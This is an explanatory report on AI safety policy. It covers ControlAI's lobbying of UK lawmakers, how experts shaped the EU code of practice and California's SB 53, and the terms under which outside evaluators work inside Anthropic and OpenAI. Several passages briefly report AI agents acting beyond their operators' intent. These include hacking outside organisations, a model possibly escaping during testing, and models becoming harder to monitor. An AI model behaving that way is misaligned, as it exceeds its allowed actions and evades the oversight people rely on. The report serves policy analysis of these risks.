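ControlAI clearly caused some of these events. It drafted the ban bill, and both Lords sponsors thanked it for its help. Without ControlAI, those speeches and the bill's text would have been different or wouldn't exist.

The signatures are harder to interpret. About half the briefed lawmakers who didn't already support the campaign signed afterwards. But ControlAI says it contacted all of the roughly 1,400 UK lawmakers, so only about one in nine of those contacted had a meeting. Those who accepted were probably more open to the message than those who ignored the emails. Lord Fairfax, for example, had first spoken about AI in the Lords in his twenties and had raised it again about a year before the campaign started. In Zelizer's randomised study of veterans' bills, briefings mostly moved legislators who were already inclined to agree.

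The conversion rate also leaves many signatures unexplained. If 160 meetings were each with a different lawmaker and 48.5% of those lawmakers signed, the meetings account for about 78 signatures, and the other 47 or so came some other way. ControlAI attributes 5 to 10 signatures to emails from constituents. Some of the remaining lawmakers may have signed because colleagues had, which is how the campaign hopes support will spread, but nobody has published a breakdown.

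The success rate also seems to have risen. A third of the first 70 is about 23 people, which leaves 55 of the 78 for the next 90 meetings, or 61%. The advisers may have become better at briefing. Signing is also less risky for a lawmaker who sees 80 colleagues' names on the list, and some of the 55 may be early contacts who signed months later.

Meanwhile, AI was constantly in the news. Lord Fairfax based his debate on a warning from the head of MI5. Speakers in both debates cited a cyberattack that Anthropic had found its model carrying out largely by itself. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute did things their operators had not intended, as the AI minister told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026). When Burnham gave his warning in November, he quoted a letter that the institute had sent him the day before. Byrne,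 the MP who questioned him, credits another influence in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), writing that many of Burnham's principles were in a report Byrne's committee had published a fortnight earlier. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office by May, so it may have contributed, but the institute's letter is a much more direct explanation for Burnham's warning.

Baroness Foster saw the second Lords debate in a month as a sign of growing concern. But ControlAI had helped the sponsors of both debates, so the number of debates partly reflected ControlAI's own work.

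An experiment could separate these causes, and ControlAI is well placed to run one because it is expanding into new countries. Suppose it picked 300 members of a 600-seat parliament at random, invited them to briefings and waited a year before inviting the rest. It would then compare everyone it had invited, including those who never replied, with everyone it hadn't, so the comparison wouldn't be biased by keen members accepting more often. If 10 members of each group would have spoken about loss of control anyway, and briefings prompted 15 more, the count would be 25 against 10. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. Briefed members might persuade colleagues in the other group, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

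### A comparison with eight other campaigns

The fullest outside assessment, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, isn't independent. Its two authors, one of whom is lgonza, belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and whose founders include some ControlAI staff. ControlAI also commented on the draft. The authors disclose all this and invite criticism.

A comparison of ControlAI with eight British campaigns, covering recruitment, staff and the advantages each had at launch, put ControlAI's speed "at or near the top". The closest match is Zero Hour, a small group that asks parliamentarians to support a climate and nature bill. Zero Hour had 246 supporters after about five and a half years, or 45 a year. ControlAI gained 125 in 16 months, or 94 a year, with about three staff working on Parliament.

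The ranking depends on which legislators you count. Zero Hour's total includes only MPs and peers, while 32 of ControlAI's signatories sit in devolved legislatures. The other 93 are split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so ControlAI has signed up about 46 MPs, or 35 a year. Zero Hour has signed up 192 MPs, also 35 a year. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about a year. MPs matter more than peers for most purposes because a government needs their votes to stay in office.

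ControlAI's recruiting at the same pace is impressive because few lawmakers had heard of its issue. By contrast, Parliament had declared a climate emergency before Zero Hour launched, and most voters already wanted an EU referendum. But a new campaign may recruit fastest in its first months, so comparing those months with a five-year average may overstate ControlAI's success.

Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate law shows that signatures can lead to legislation. The campaign won the support of 412 MPs, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act three and a half years after the campaign began. It also had at least 120 staff, a coalition of more than 100 organisations and around 200,000 people writing to their MPs.

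ControlAI has mostly reached backbenchers, while ministers decide what the government supports. lgonza and the co-author found records of at least 530 meetings on AI between ministers and industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't like-for-like, because ControlAI concentrates on Parliament, but it may help explain why so many signatures have led to little policy change.

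### Should the field do more advocacy and less research?

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that the field already knows enough to act. Its author runs CeSIA, a French think tank that does this kind of advocacy, and says readers should discount the argument accordingly. The best AI company scores 35% in a safety rating by the organisation SaferAI. A company that adopted every good practice already used in the industry would score 59%. Companies could therefore do much better without new ideas, but nobody makes them, partly because most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. US AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and the author would prefer equal numbers, or even three advocates per researcher.

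The rating supports only part of this. Political will could raise a company's rating from 35% to 59%, but the other 41 points would require measures that no company uses today, some of which probably need research. The author also wants more research of certain kinds, including studies of which explanations work on policymakers.

A reader of the 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation on AI found that about 7% raised concerns about loss of control. A search for the exact word "takeover" undercounted these concerns, matching only one submission, because the others used different terms. Fewer than 1% of submissions explicitly discussed extinction.

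The CeSIA author also doubts that one meeting changes anyone's mind. In research on doorstep canvassing, ten-minute conversations shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, so a half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff should achieve almost nothing by itself. Policymakers need to hear the same message repeatedly from independent people. But half of ControlAI's new contacts signed after one briefing, which is hard to reconcile with this view unless signing takes much less than a change of mind. If so, the later meetings matter more than the first, and the number of signatures is little guide to what they achieve.

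Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, raises a serious objection to more advocacy. He worries that a push for quick action will lock in bad rules. The CeSIA author answers that delay is worse because the chance of an AI takeover may be about even. Anyone who thinks the chance is far lower has no reason to accept that answer.

### Blunt or adapted messages

Whittlestone, who advises the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argues in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* that advocates should do three things at once. They should try to raise governments' interest in AI safety, prepare policies for when it rises, and, taking the present level of interest as given, find proposals that also serve other goals. A better system for handling AI emergencies, for example, would help a government that worries only about cyberattacks on power stations. Whittlestone insists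 that the other benefit must be genuine, because passing off a safety measure as something else is dishonest.

The CeSIA author worries about advocates who never mention what they fear. About ten organisations, most of which had publicly called for red lines on AI, once wrote a joint submission to an international consultation that named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks. The organisations thought officials would otherwise dismiss it unread. CeSIA declined to sign. A government that adopts a rule without understanding the reason for it may drop the rule as soon as it becomes inconvenient. The author accepts, though, that a first meeting sometimes goes better if advocates don't state their fears in the bluntest terms.

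ControlAI is blunt about the danger and tells every party the same thing. Its experience with the word "extinction" suggests that advocates can be too timid. But one reader of García Martínez's advice suspects that advocates could go wrong by arriving with fixed talking points and ignoring a lawmaker's constraints, skills and options. A former policy worker agrees that this is a likely mistake. García Martínez similarly advises advocates to decide which parts of a proposal are essential and compromise on the rest.

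Sobel's two proposals allow a rough comparison of the approaches. The shutdown amendment fitted into a cybersecurity bill the government already wanted, and would have been useful against threats unrelated to superintelligence. The other proposal was a bill for the ban that ControlAI actually wants. The government rejected the ban while considering narrower security measures, which sound more like the amendment. The ban proposal may have made those measures look moderate, or ministers may have been reacting to the summer's incidents. By October, ministers were still struggling to agree how far any rules should go, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

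## How do governments bring experts into rule-writing?

A government that wants expert help with an AI rule must decide who picks the experts, who else can comment and who makes the final decision. The EU and California made very different choices when they wrote their rules for the most capable models. Governments have also commissioned scientific assessments that inform many countries' rules but contain no draft rules themselves.

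| | EU Code of Practice | California working group | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picked the experts | The EU's AI Office | Governor Newsom | Britain picked the chair, and governments nominated advisers |
| Who could comment | About 1,000 registered participants | Anyone | Invited reviewers |
| What changed between versions | Fundamental rights left the core list of risks | Mostly newer evidence | Each edition covers new research |
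| Who decided on the rule | The Commission, with member states | The legislature and the governor | Nobody, since it recommends no policy |

### A code with a thousand participants

The AI Act gave the EU only a year to spell out the law's duties for general-purpose models, too little time for the committees that normally write European standards, so lawmakers provided for a code of practice. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the AI Office first planned to draft the code in private but dropped that plan under public and political pressure. The office asked for written views in the summer of 2024 and received over 400. About 1,000 participants attended the first meeting on 30 September. More than two-thirds were academics or individual experts, 21% came from industry and 4% from companies that develop the models.

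The participants joined four working groups, covering transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and companies' internal governance. Thirteen independent experts chaired the groups and wrote the text. Nine of them handled the safety chapter (Campos, 2025, *The EU Code of Practice*), including Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Anka Reuel, who had shown that earlier laws relied on techniques that did not yet exist. Campos, who runs the rating organisation SaferAI, calls the process "highly expert-driven" and a major success. He points out that very few people know much about managing the risks of frontier models, which helps explain why the same experts keep appearing.

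Drafting of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice moved quickly. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, published on 14 November 2024. They sent 354 written submissions, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), and the second draft came out three weeks after the deadline. To read every submission in that time, the chairs would have had to read about 17 a day while rewriting the text. The next comment period ran over Christmas, and participants then had 19 days to comment on the third draft, published on 11 March 2025.

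A large company can assign a team to a schedule like this, while a charity with one policy officer may have to skip a round. According to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), some critics liked how open the process was but found that its speed and technical difficulty kept people out.

Model developers also had more than ten workshops of their own, by Campos's count. CSIS predicted at the outset that the frankest exchanges would take place there, which could make the other groups less relevant. Developers had this separate access partly because the AI Act, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, gives them a leading role in drawing up the code and everyone else a supporting one. For the last round, the chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and for companies that build products on other firms' models, according to the European Commission's *Third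 Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

The drafts moved in both directions:

| Subject | What changed | Whom it favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Basic wording | "Signatories will" became "Signatories commit to" in the second draft | Companies |
| Incident reports | The second draft added that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing | Companies |
| Review of a company's safety framework | Yearly in the first draft, every six months in the second | Safety groups |
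| Outside assessment before release | Only in limited cases in the second draft, a stronger requirement in the third | Companies, then safety groups |
| Publishing safety documents | Encouraged in the second draft, required only where necessary in the third | Companies |
| Risks to fundamental rights | Optional in the third draft | Companies |

CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice* describes most of the changes in the second draft and sorts the participants into factions. Civil society was split between groups worried about catastrophic risks, consumer and human rights groups, and copyright holders. All three wanted stricter rules, but on different subjects, so a concession to one could leave the others with nothing.

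### How fundamental rights left the core list

Signatories whose models are advanced enough to pose systemic risk must assess a core list of such risks, while other signatories only make commitments on transparency and copyright. The first draft's list included large-scale discrimination, but the third draft cut the list to four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Discrimination, privacy and other fundamental rights issues went into a second list, whose label changed from "additional" to "optional", as Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* reports.

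The label affected what a company had to do about a risk. For each core risk, a company has to define tiers of severity and decide which tier is unacceptable. For a risk on the second list, the third draft required a company to go further only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and "specific to the high impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Outside assessors had to examine only the risks the company had identified, so they had no duty to point out any it had omitted.

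The drafters started from the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers risks specific to the most advanced models. If a small, old model discriminates against job applicants as badly as a new one does, the risk isn't specific to advanced models. The drafters also wrote that risks like this were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", such as the EU's rules on data protection and online platforms. Tech Policy Press reports that someone involved also gave an economic reason at a workshop for civil society, describing a need to ask less of AI companies so that Europe wouldn't miss out on innovation.

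The fullest reply is *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. It points out that the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly mentions fundamental rights, and that under the Act, this risk increases with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. A biased model that thousands of companies build on can do more damage than an equally capable biased model that nobody uses.

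CDT also argues that the other laws leave gaps. The EU's platform law requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and many model developers run neither. The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to a company that turns a model into a product such as a hiring tool, but the company only has to address risks it can reduce through the tool's design or by giving users technical information. It may be unable to fix bias in the model itself, and the draft code didn't require the model's developer to share its own checks for bias.

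Its strongest objection is that discrimination passes the drafters' own test. Research on dialect found that larger models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against it, so in that case the risk grew with model size. This evidence covers only one kind of prejudice and doesn't show that discrimination in general gets worse in the most advanced models, but it makes a blanket exclusion hard to justify. The argument that other laws already cover discrimination is also weaker than it looks, because hacking is illegal too and cyberattacks stayed on the core list.

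CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, objected that the draft had also downgraded the risks of child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. Members of the European Parliament sent a separate letter. Its first signatory, Brando Benifei, who had helped negotiate the AI Act, told Fortune (2025) that the political climate might have contributed to the change, since the Trump administration was hostile to European technology rules.

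The final code kept the four core risks, but it requires companies to consider fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks. Benifei counted the provisions on rights as a success.

American state committees' reports often covered discrimination and never covered AI pursuing its own goals, which is almost the reverse of the core list. Nine specialists in AI risk wrote the EU's safety chapter, while the state committees had different aims and heard different witnesses. The choice of experts probably made some difference, but the contrast doesn't prove that it produced the list, since the same nine had included discrimination at first.

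### Did American companies weaken the text?

Shortly before the code appeared, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies private meetings and exclusive access to the latest version. Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official, and Amin Oueslati works at The Future Society, a nonprofit that favours strong rules. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that members of Parliament made a similar complaint about the final text. They alleged that the Commission had allowed last-minute cuts to public transparency and weaker risk assessment, and that most developers had reportedly seen the full draft while Parliament had not been consulted.

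Gardhouse and colleagues also mention the charge, but their source is Oueslati's article, and he is one of their co-authors. *Coded for Privileged Access*, by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, offers separate evidence. The group obtained a confidential lobbying paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* quotes the finding of Corporate Europe Observatory's investigation with LobbyControl that big technology companies had "structural advantages" from early on.

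The companies also had leverage because the code is voluntary and they could threaten not to sign. The Commission was under pressure to show that the AI Act doesn't hold back innovation, and signatures from leading developers were the best way to show it. Tech Policy Press' *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code Is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike* describes how the Commission first offered a grace period in private meetings with developers. Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission had more power than it was using, since it could give the code general validity across the EU without any signatures.

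Companies replied that the drafts went further than the law. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Heiber and Torres (2024) said the first draft would burden American companies disproportionately and raised concerns about security and intellectual property. Developers also said that compulsory outside assessments would be unworkable. In *AI Act* (2025), CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, still called the final code a "disproportionate burden". The association also complained that companies had only three weeks before the duties took effect.

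Some of this criticism was fair. The CSIS analyst, who supported the code, agreed that one measure in the second draft seemed to create a new duty for companies that build on other firms' models, one that the Act was not meant to impose, and noted that the Act did not provide for the draft's internal deadlines. She warned that a code written "against" industry would have no legitimacy.

The companies' special access is much easier to show than what they gained from it. Several changes favored them, but the third draft strengthened outside assessment, which they had opposed. Removing fundamental rights from the list suited them, but the drafters had a legal argument for it, and some safety researchers may have preferred a shorter list anyway. Chatham House proposed that the AI Office publish a report on the drafting, covering which meetings should be open and how to handle lobbying by very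 powerful companies. If that report also set the developers' comments beside each change, it would show most of what they gained.

Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained in July 2025 of "over-reach" that would stifle work on the most advanced models in Europe, Chatham House reports. But Meta had already announced in February, before the third draft existed, that it wouldn't sign, so its refusal is weak evidence about the final text. Google signed despite warning that the code could slow Europe down. By 2026, 24 developers had signed, but not Meta. Meta must still comply with the AI Act and show that it does by other means.

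### The code in use

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then. The office now expected companies to have their documents ready, and to have either signed the code or complied with its three chapters in another way. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

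Virkkunen told Euractiv that the EU's requests to AI developers covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). They came a few weeks after the Hugging Face hack, which OpenAI had reported to the EU under the AI Act. The hack did not meet California's reporting threshold.

By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the investigation raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the law reaches. The Act applies to companies that place models on the EU market, and a model still in testing may not count as placed on the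 market. The code's drafters asked companies to manage risks over a model's whole life, but the code is voluntary and can't extend the Act.

In November the Commission asked both companies for more information about how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter from three nonprofits, two members of Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories want the Commission to be ready to move from questions to fines and removal from the market if necessary. They also want the EU to build the capacity to check what companies declare about their computing power and test results. This would close the largest gap in the code, which lets each company choose and justify the methods it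 considers appropriate.

So far the code has given officials a list of things to ask about. No fine or ban has yet tested whether its commitments hold when a company disagrees.

Two permanent bodies now advise the enforcers. One is a scientific panel chaired by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, and the other is an advisory forum that represents business and civil society. In November the forum elected two co-chairs, one from a Portuguese AI company and the other from CDT's European branch, which had opposed the change on fundamental rights.

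### California asks a smaller group

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he said he would seek advice from leading experts. Three people led the resulting working group: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley.

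Supporters of strict rules had reason to expect very little from the experts. Governor Gavin Newsom alone had chosen them, and he had just vetoed SB 1047, the bill they were to improve on. One of them, Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed the bill. Investors in World Labs, a start-up she co-founded, included Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against it. She had also co-written the 2024 article that called for "a high evidentiary standard" before governments restrict AI.

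The group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments for about three weeks and released its final report in June. It took no position on any particular bill, but it argued that policy should take account of risks that nobody has yet observed if there is good reason to expect them. It also recommended several duties that would produce evidence. The final version kept the main recommendations and added newer findings about what models could do.

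| Recommendation | What SB 53 did |
|---|---|
| Make developers disclose their safety practices | Adopted: large developers must publish a safety framework |
| Collect reports of incidents | Adopted, with a narrow definition of an incident |
| Protect whistleblowers | Adopted for some employees |
| Avoid relying on a single threshold | Partly adopted: the strictest duties depend on both computing power and yearly revenue above $500 million |
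| Have outsiders assess risks, and protect good-faith researchers from legal action | Not adopted: developers only have to disclose how far they used outside evaluators |

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement before the final vote. The law therefore adopted the recommendations that ask companies to supply information, but not the one that would let outsiders check it. The open letter criticizes a similar weakness in the EU, although the EU's code at least asks for outside assessment in some cases.

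Li's earlier opposition probably helped the report. When people known to be wary of regulation recommend disclosure and incident reports, companies find it harder to dismiss the advice as alarmist. It was also clear who was responsible, because elected politicians decided which recommendations to adopt and voters could see which ones they had left out. In Brussels, the experts wrote the commitments themselves, so it is harder to tell which choices were theirs.

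California's method had less protection against a bad choice of experts. A governor who wanted to avoid action on the issue could have picked three people who would recommend nothing, and a few weeks of public comments would hardly have changed that.

### Assessments that recommend nothing

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley. Bengio led 96 experts in writing the first full edition, which appeared in January 2025. They worked with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The advisers and other reviewers comment on drafts, but the writers keep control of the content. The writers can use sources that haven't been peer-reviewed, as Bommasani (2025) explains in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*. They judge each source by its originality, its impact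 and how openly it sets out its methods and limitations.

This is sensible in a field where much of the important work reaches journals too late or not at all. It also means that a lot depends on who the writers are. Including critics of strict regulation, such as Kapoor and Bommasani, gives some protection, because they are likely to notice weak sources that others would accept.

Bommasani wants something more ambitious. He distinguishes producing evidence, putting it together and reaching a consensus on what it shows. Thousands of papers do the first and Bengio's report does the second, but when he wrote, he knew of no established process for the third. His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which works roughly as follows:

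1. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau of scientists selects authors by expertise, region, gender and discipline.
2. The authors meet repeatedly and look for agreement by argument rather than by voting. Where they can't agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical ranges.
3. Outside experts review several drafts.
4. Governments edit the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misstates the science.

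The last step gives governments a stake in the text, so it is awkward for them to dispute the science later. However, Bommasani acknowledges the criticism that groups seeking consensus concentrate on expected outcomes, where they can agree on numbers, and play down extreme possibilities. AI experts also disagree most about extreme risks, such as loss of control. A consensus statement could therefore be most cautious about the risk that policymakers most want explained.

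He proposes that NeurIPS, the machine learning conference, take on the job. It drew over 16,000 people in 2024 and has more standing among researchers than any summit. He thinks the government summits are too political, and contrasts Vice President Harris's call in 2023 to address "the full spectrum of AI risk" with Vice President Vance's statement in 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety. NeurIPS could start with a standing working group, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys before and after. It would first address two technical questions, which model evaluations are trustworthy and which thresholds should decide whom a rule covers. The AI Act, for example, requires "state of the art" evaluations, but nobody has the authority to define them.

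Bommasani expects some researchers to object that the conference shouldn't involve itself in policy, and others to object that the field is too divided. He replies that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely, and that people who disagree about the risks can still agree on how to measure them. Both replies are reasonable for the two questions he picks.

Bommasani is less convincing about financial conflicts of interest. AI companies employ many of the people who attend NeurIPS and provide much of its funding, and industry is represented in its leadership. He thinks the conference could manage this much as it handles conflicts of interest in reviewing papers. But a reviewer with a conflict can hand the paper to someone else. If the question is where to set a threshold for regulating the field's largest employers, many attendees have a conflict, and excluding them would remove much of the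 expertise.

Experts may also know little about AI safety. Most of the experts Field contacted had published at NeurIPS, and most of those who replied hardly knew the term "instrumental convergence". If such a group voted on loss of control, the result would mainly reflect first impressions. Repeated discussion like the IPCC's could fix this, if busy researchers are willing to spend the time.

The UN has since set up a body closer to the climate model. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members who serve as individuals. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The panel mainly produces a yearly summary report that informs policy without prescribing it, and the Assembly scheduled the first for a meeting of governments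 in Geneva in July 2026. Its membership rules spread influence far more widely than the EU's choice of 13 experts did. But the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, voted against the appointments, and the panel can't make those companies hand over evidence.

### Asking experts in rounds

A government can also consult experts without holding a meeting. In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire separately, the organisers send round a summary of the answers and reasons, and everyone answers again. The answers are anonymous, so a famous professor's opinion carries no more weight than anyone else's. Organisers use a traditional Delphi study to bring the group towards agreement, and a "policy Delphi" to find out where people disagree and why.

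In 2024, just before drafting of the code began, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues ran a policy Delphi, a multi-round survey of experts, on European AI rules (*Governing rapid technological change*, 2025). They invited 203 experts, and 29 took part in at least one of the two rounds. The experts thought that AI would probably develop too fast for governments to keep up. They ranked enforcement resources as the most important factor in keeping the AI Act from going out of date, ahead of the Act's flexible definitions. They also wanted more participation by citizens and stronger international institutions, but didn't expect either to happen.

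Roughly 15 panel members (80%) disagreed that the EU should keep relying on industry self-regulation, including codes of practice. Only one of those who answered the second round worked in industry. The panel's make-up doesn't fully explain the result, because if a fifth of the panel had come from industry, as at the code's first meeting, and all of them had supported self-regulation, about two-thirds of the panel would still have opposed it. A bigger worry is who chose to reply, since 86% of those invited took no part.

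The study also departed from the usual method, as the organisers did not show the first round's results in full and seven of the 19 people in the second round were new. This made it closer to two linked surveys than to a discussion in which people reconsider their views, so it can't show whether hearing the other side's reasons would have changed anyone's mind.

### Who pays the experts?

Members of the US Congress often get expert help by hosting fellows whose salaries someone else pays. In October 2023 POLITICO reported that Open Philanthropy, the donor now called Coefficient Giving, was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains and places them.

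Critics saw a conflict of interest. The donor believes AI could cause a catastrophe, and it had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Some rules its grantees favoured, such as licences for the most powerful models, might have protected those companies from smaller rivals. Critics also feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention away from present harms such as discrimination.

Horizon and its defenders answered that the donor doesn't choose the fellows or direct their work, and that the host offices decide whom to take and what to assign. Externally funded fellowships have brought scientists to Congress since the 1970s, and without them many offices would have nobody who understands the technology and would rely on lobbyists to explain it. Two months later, POLITICO reported that AI companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, were helping to pay for congressional fellows through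 the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

The defence deals with the crudest version of the charge, that a donor was dictating bills, but is less effective against the concern about selection. A donor who never speaks to a fellow still decides which programme exists and what it covers, and a programme on the risks of advanced AI will attract people who already take them seriously. An office can therefore choose freely among candidates who share much the same outlook.

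Congress could reduce the problem by publishing what each fellow works on and who pays them, or remove it by paying for its own technical staff.

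## Can experts with inside knowledge of AI companies inform governments?

Technical staff employed by Congress would still depend on AI companies for much of the evidence. Companies use their newest models internally before outsiders can test them, and they hold the records of training, monitoring and accidents. The people who could tell a government whether these models resist control are therefore mostly employees, or outsiders given access by a company. Contracts and company policies limit what both groups can say.

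### Why evaluators want to work inside

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only a model's final version, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses too much. A model could do serious harm inside the company long before release, for example by trying to corrupt the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and testing the model reveals little about those. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to do embedded work, but the Hugging Face hack is good evidence for it, since the hack happened much earlier in development than any final test.

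An embedded evaluator works inside a company with access close to an employee's. After the hack, Anthropic promised to admit such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed on 12 September by promising "employee-like access". Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

### What the evaluators can see and publish

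Anthropic announced its terms in October and OpenAI in November.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Six METR staff, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Staff from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each within an agreed scope |
| Redaction and delay | Anthropic can require redactions in preset categories, and decides what falls within them | OpenAI can seek redactions of confidential information and request delays |
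| Veto over publication | None over METR's findings | None over whole reports, but Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |

Under the terms described in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR gets more access and broader rights to publish than the company's other evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. But bank examiners work for authorities that can order a bank to change, while METR can only publish what it finds, and Anthropic has the last word on which details are too sensitive to publish.

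OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes assessors with different jobs. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

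Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the most detailed conditions. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff have six weeks from early December to review the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception and manipulation. OpenAI must approve each person and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish its requests and any refusals.

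Transluce can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its public report can cover only released models. This removes much of the benefit of inside access, since the hack involved the kind of early development that outsiders can't see. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which may be able to act on them but isn't a government.

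Apollo also cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo can report this if it finds it in the logs. Without logs, it needs OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

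This rule reasonably gives OpenAI a chance to correct the record if an engineer is wrong. But the most useful information an employee has is often not written down. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must also bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so the employee can't raise a concern in confidence.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports both sides. Transluce's own announcement is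 the best evidence on whether OpenAI has kept Altman's promise, since it describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. He agrees that they fall short of the promise but is glad the assessments are happening, since nobody forced OpenAI to allow them.

Money could also compromise evaluators. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in customers trusting the technology. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and office space. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to propose by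 15 December ways governments could help, such as funding evaluators and protecting their independence.

### What redaction costs

Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is the clearest example of what outside readers lose as a result.

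For that study, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than redacting only the preset categories it described in October. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

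This reason is serious because, if METR had explained exactly what made Anthropic's research faster, competitors could have copied it, and a warning about acceleration would have caused more acceleration. But the details are also worth a lot of money to Anthropic, so outsiders can't tell whether a particular redaction was made for safety or for profit.

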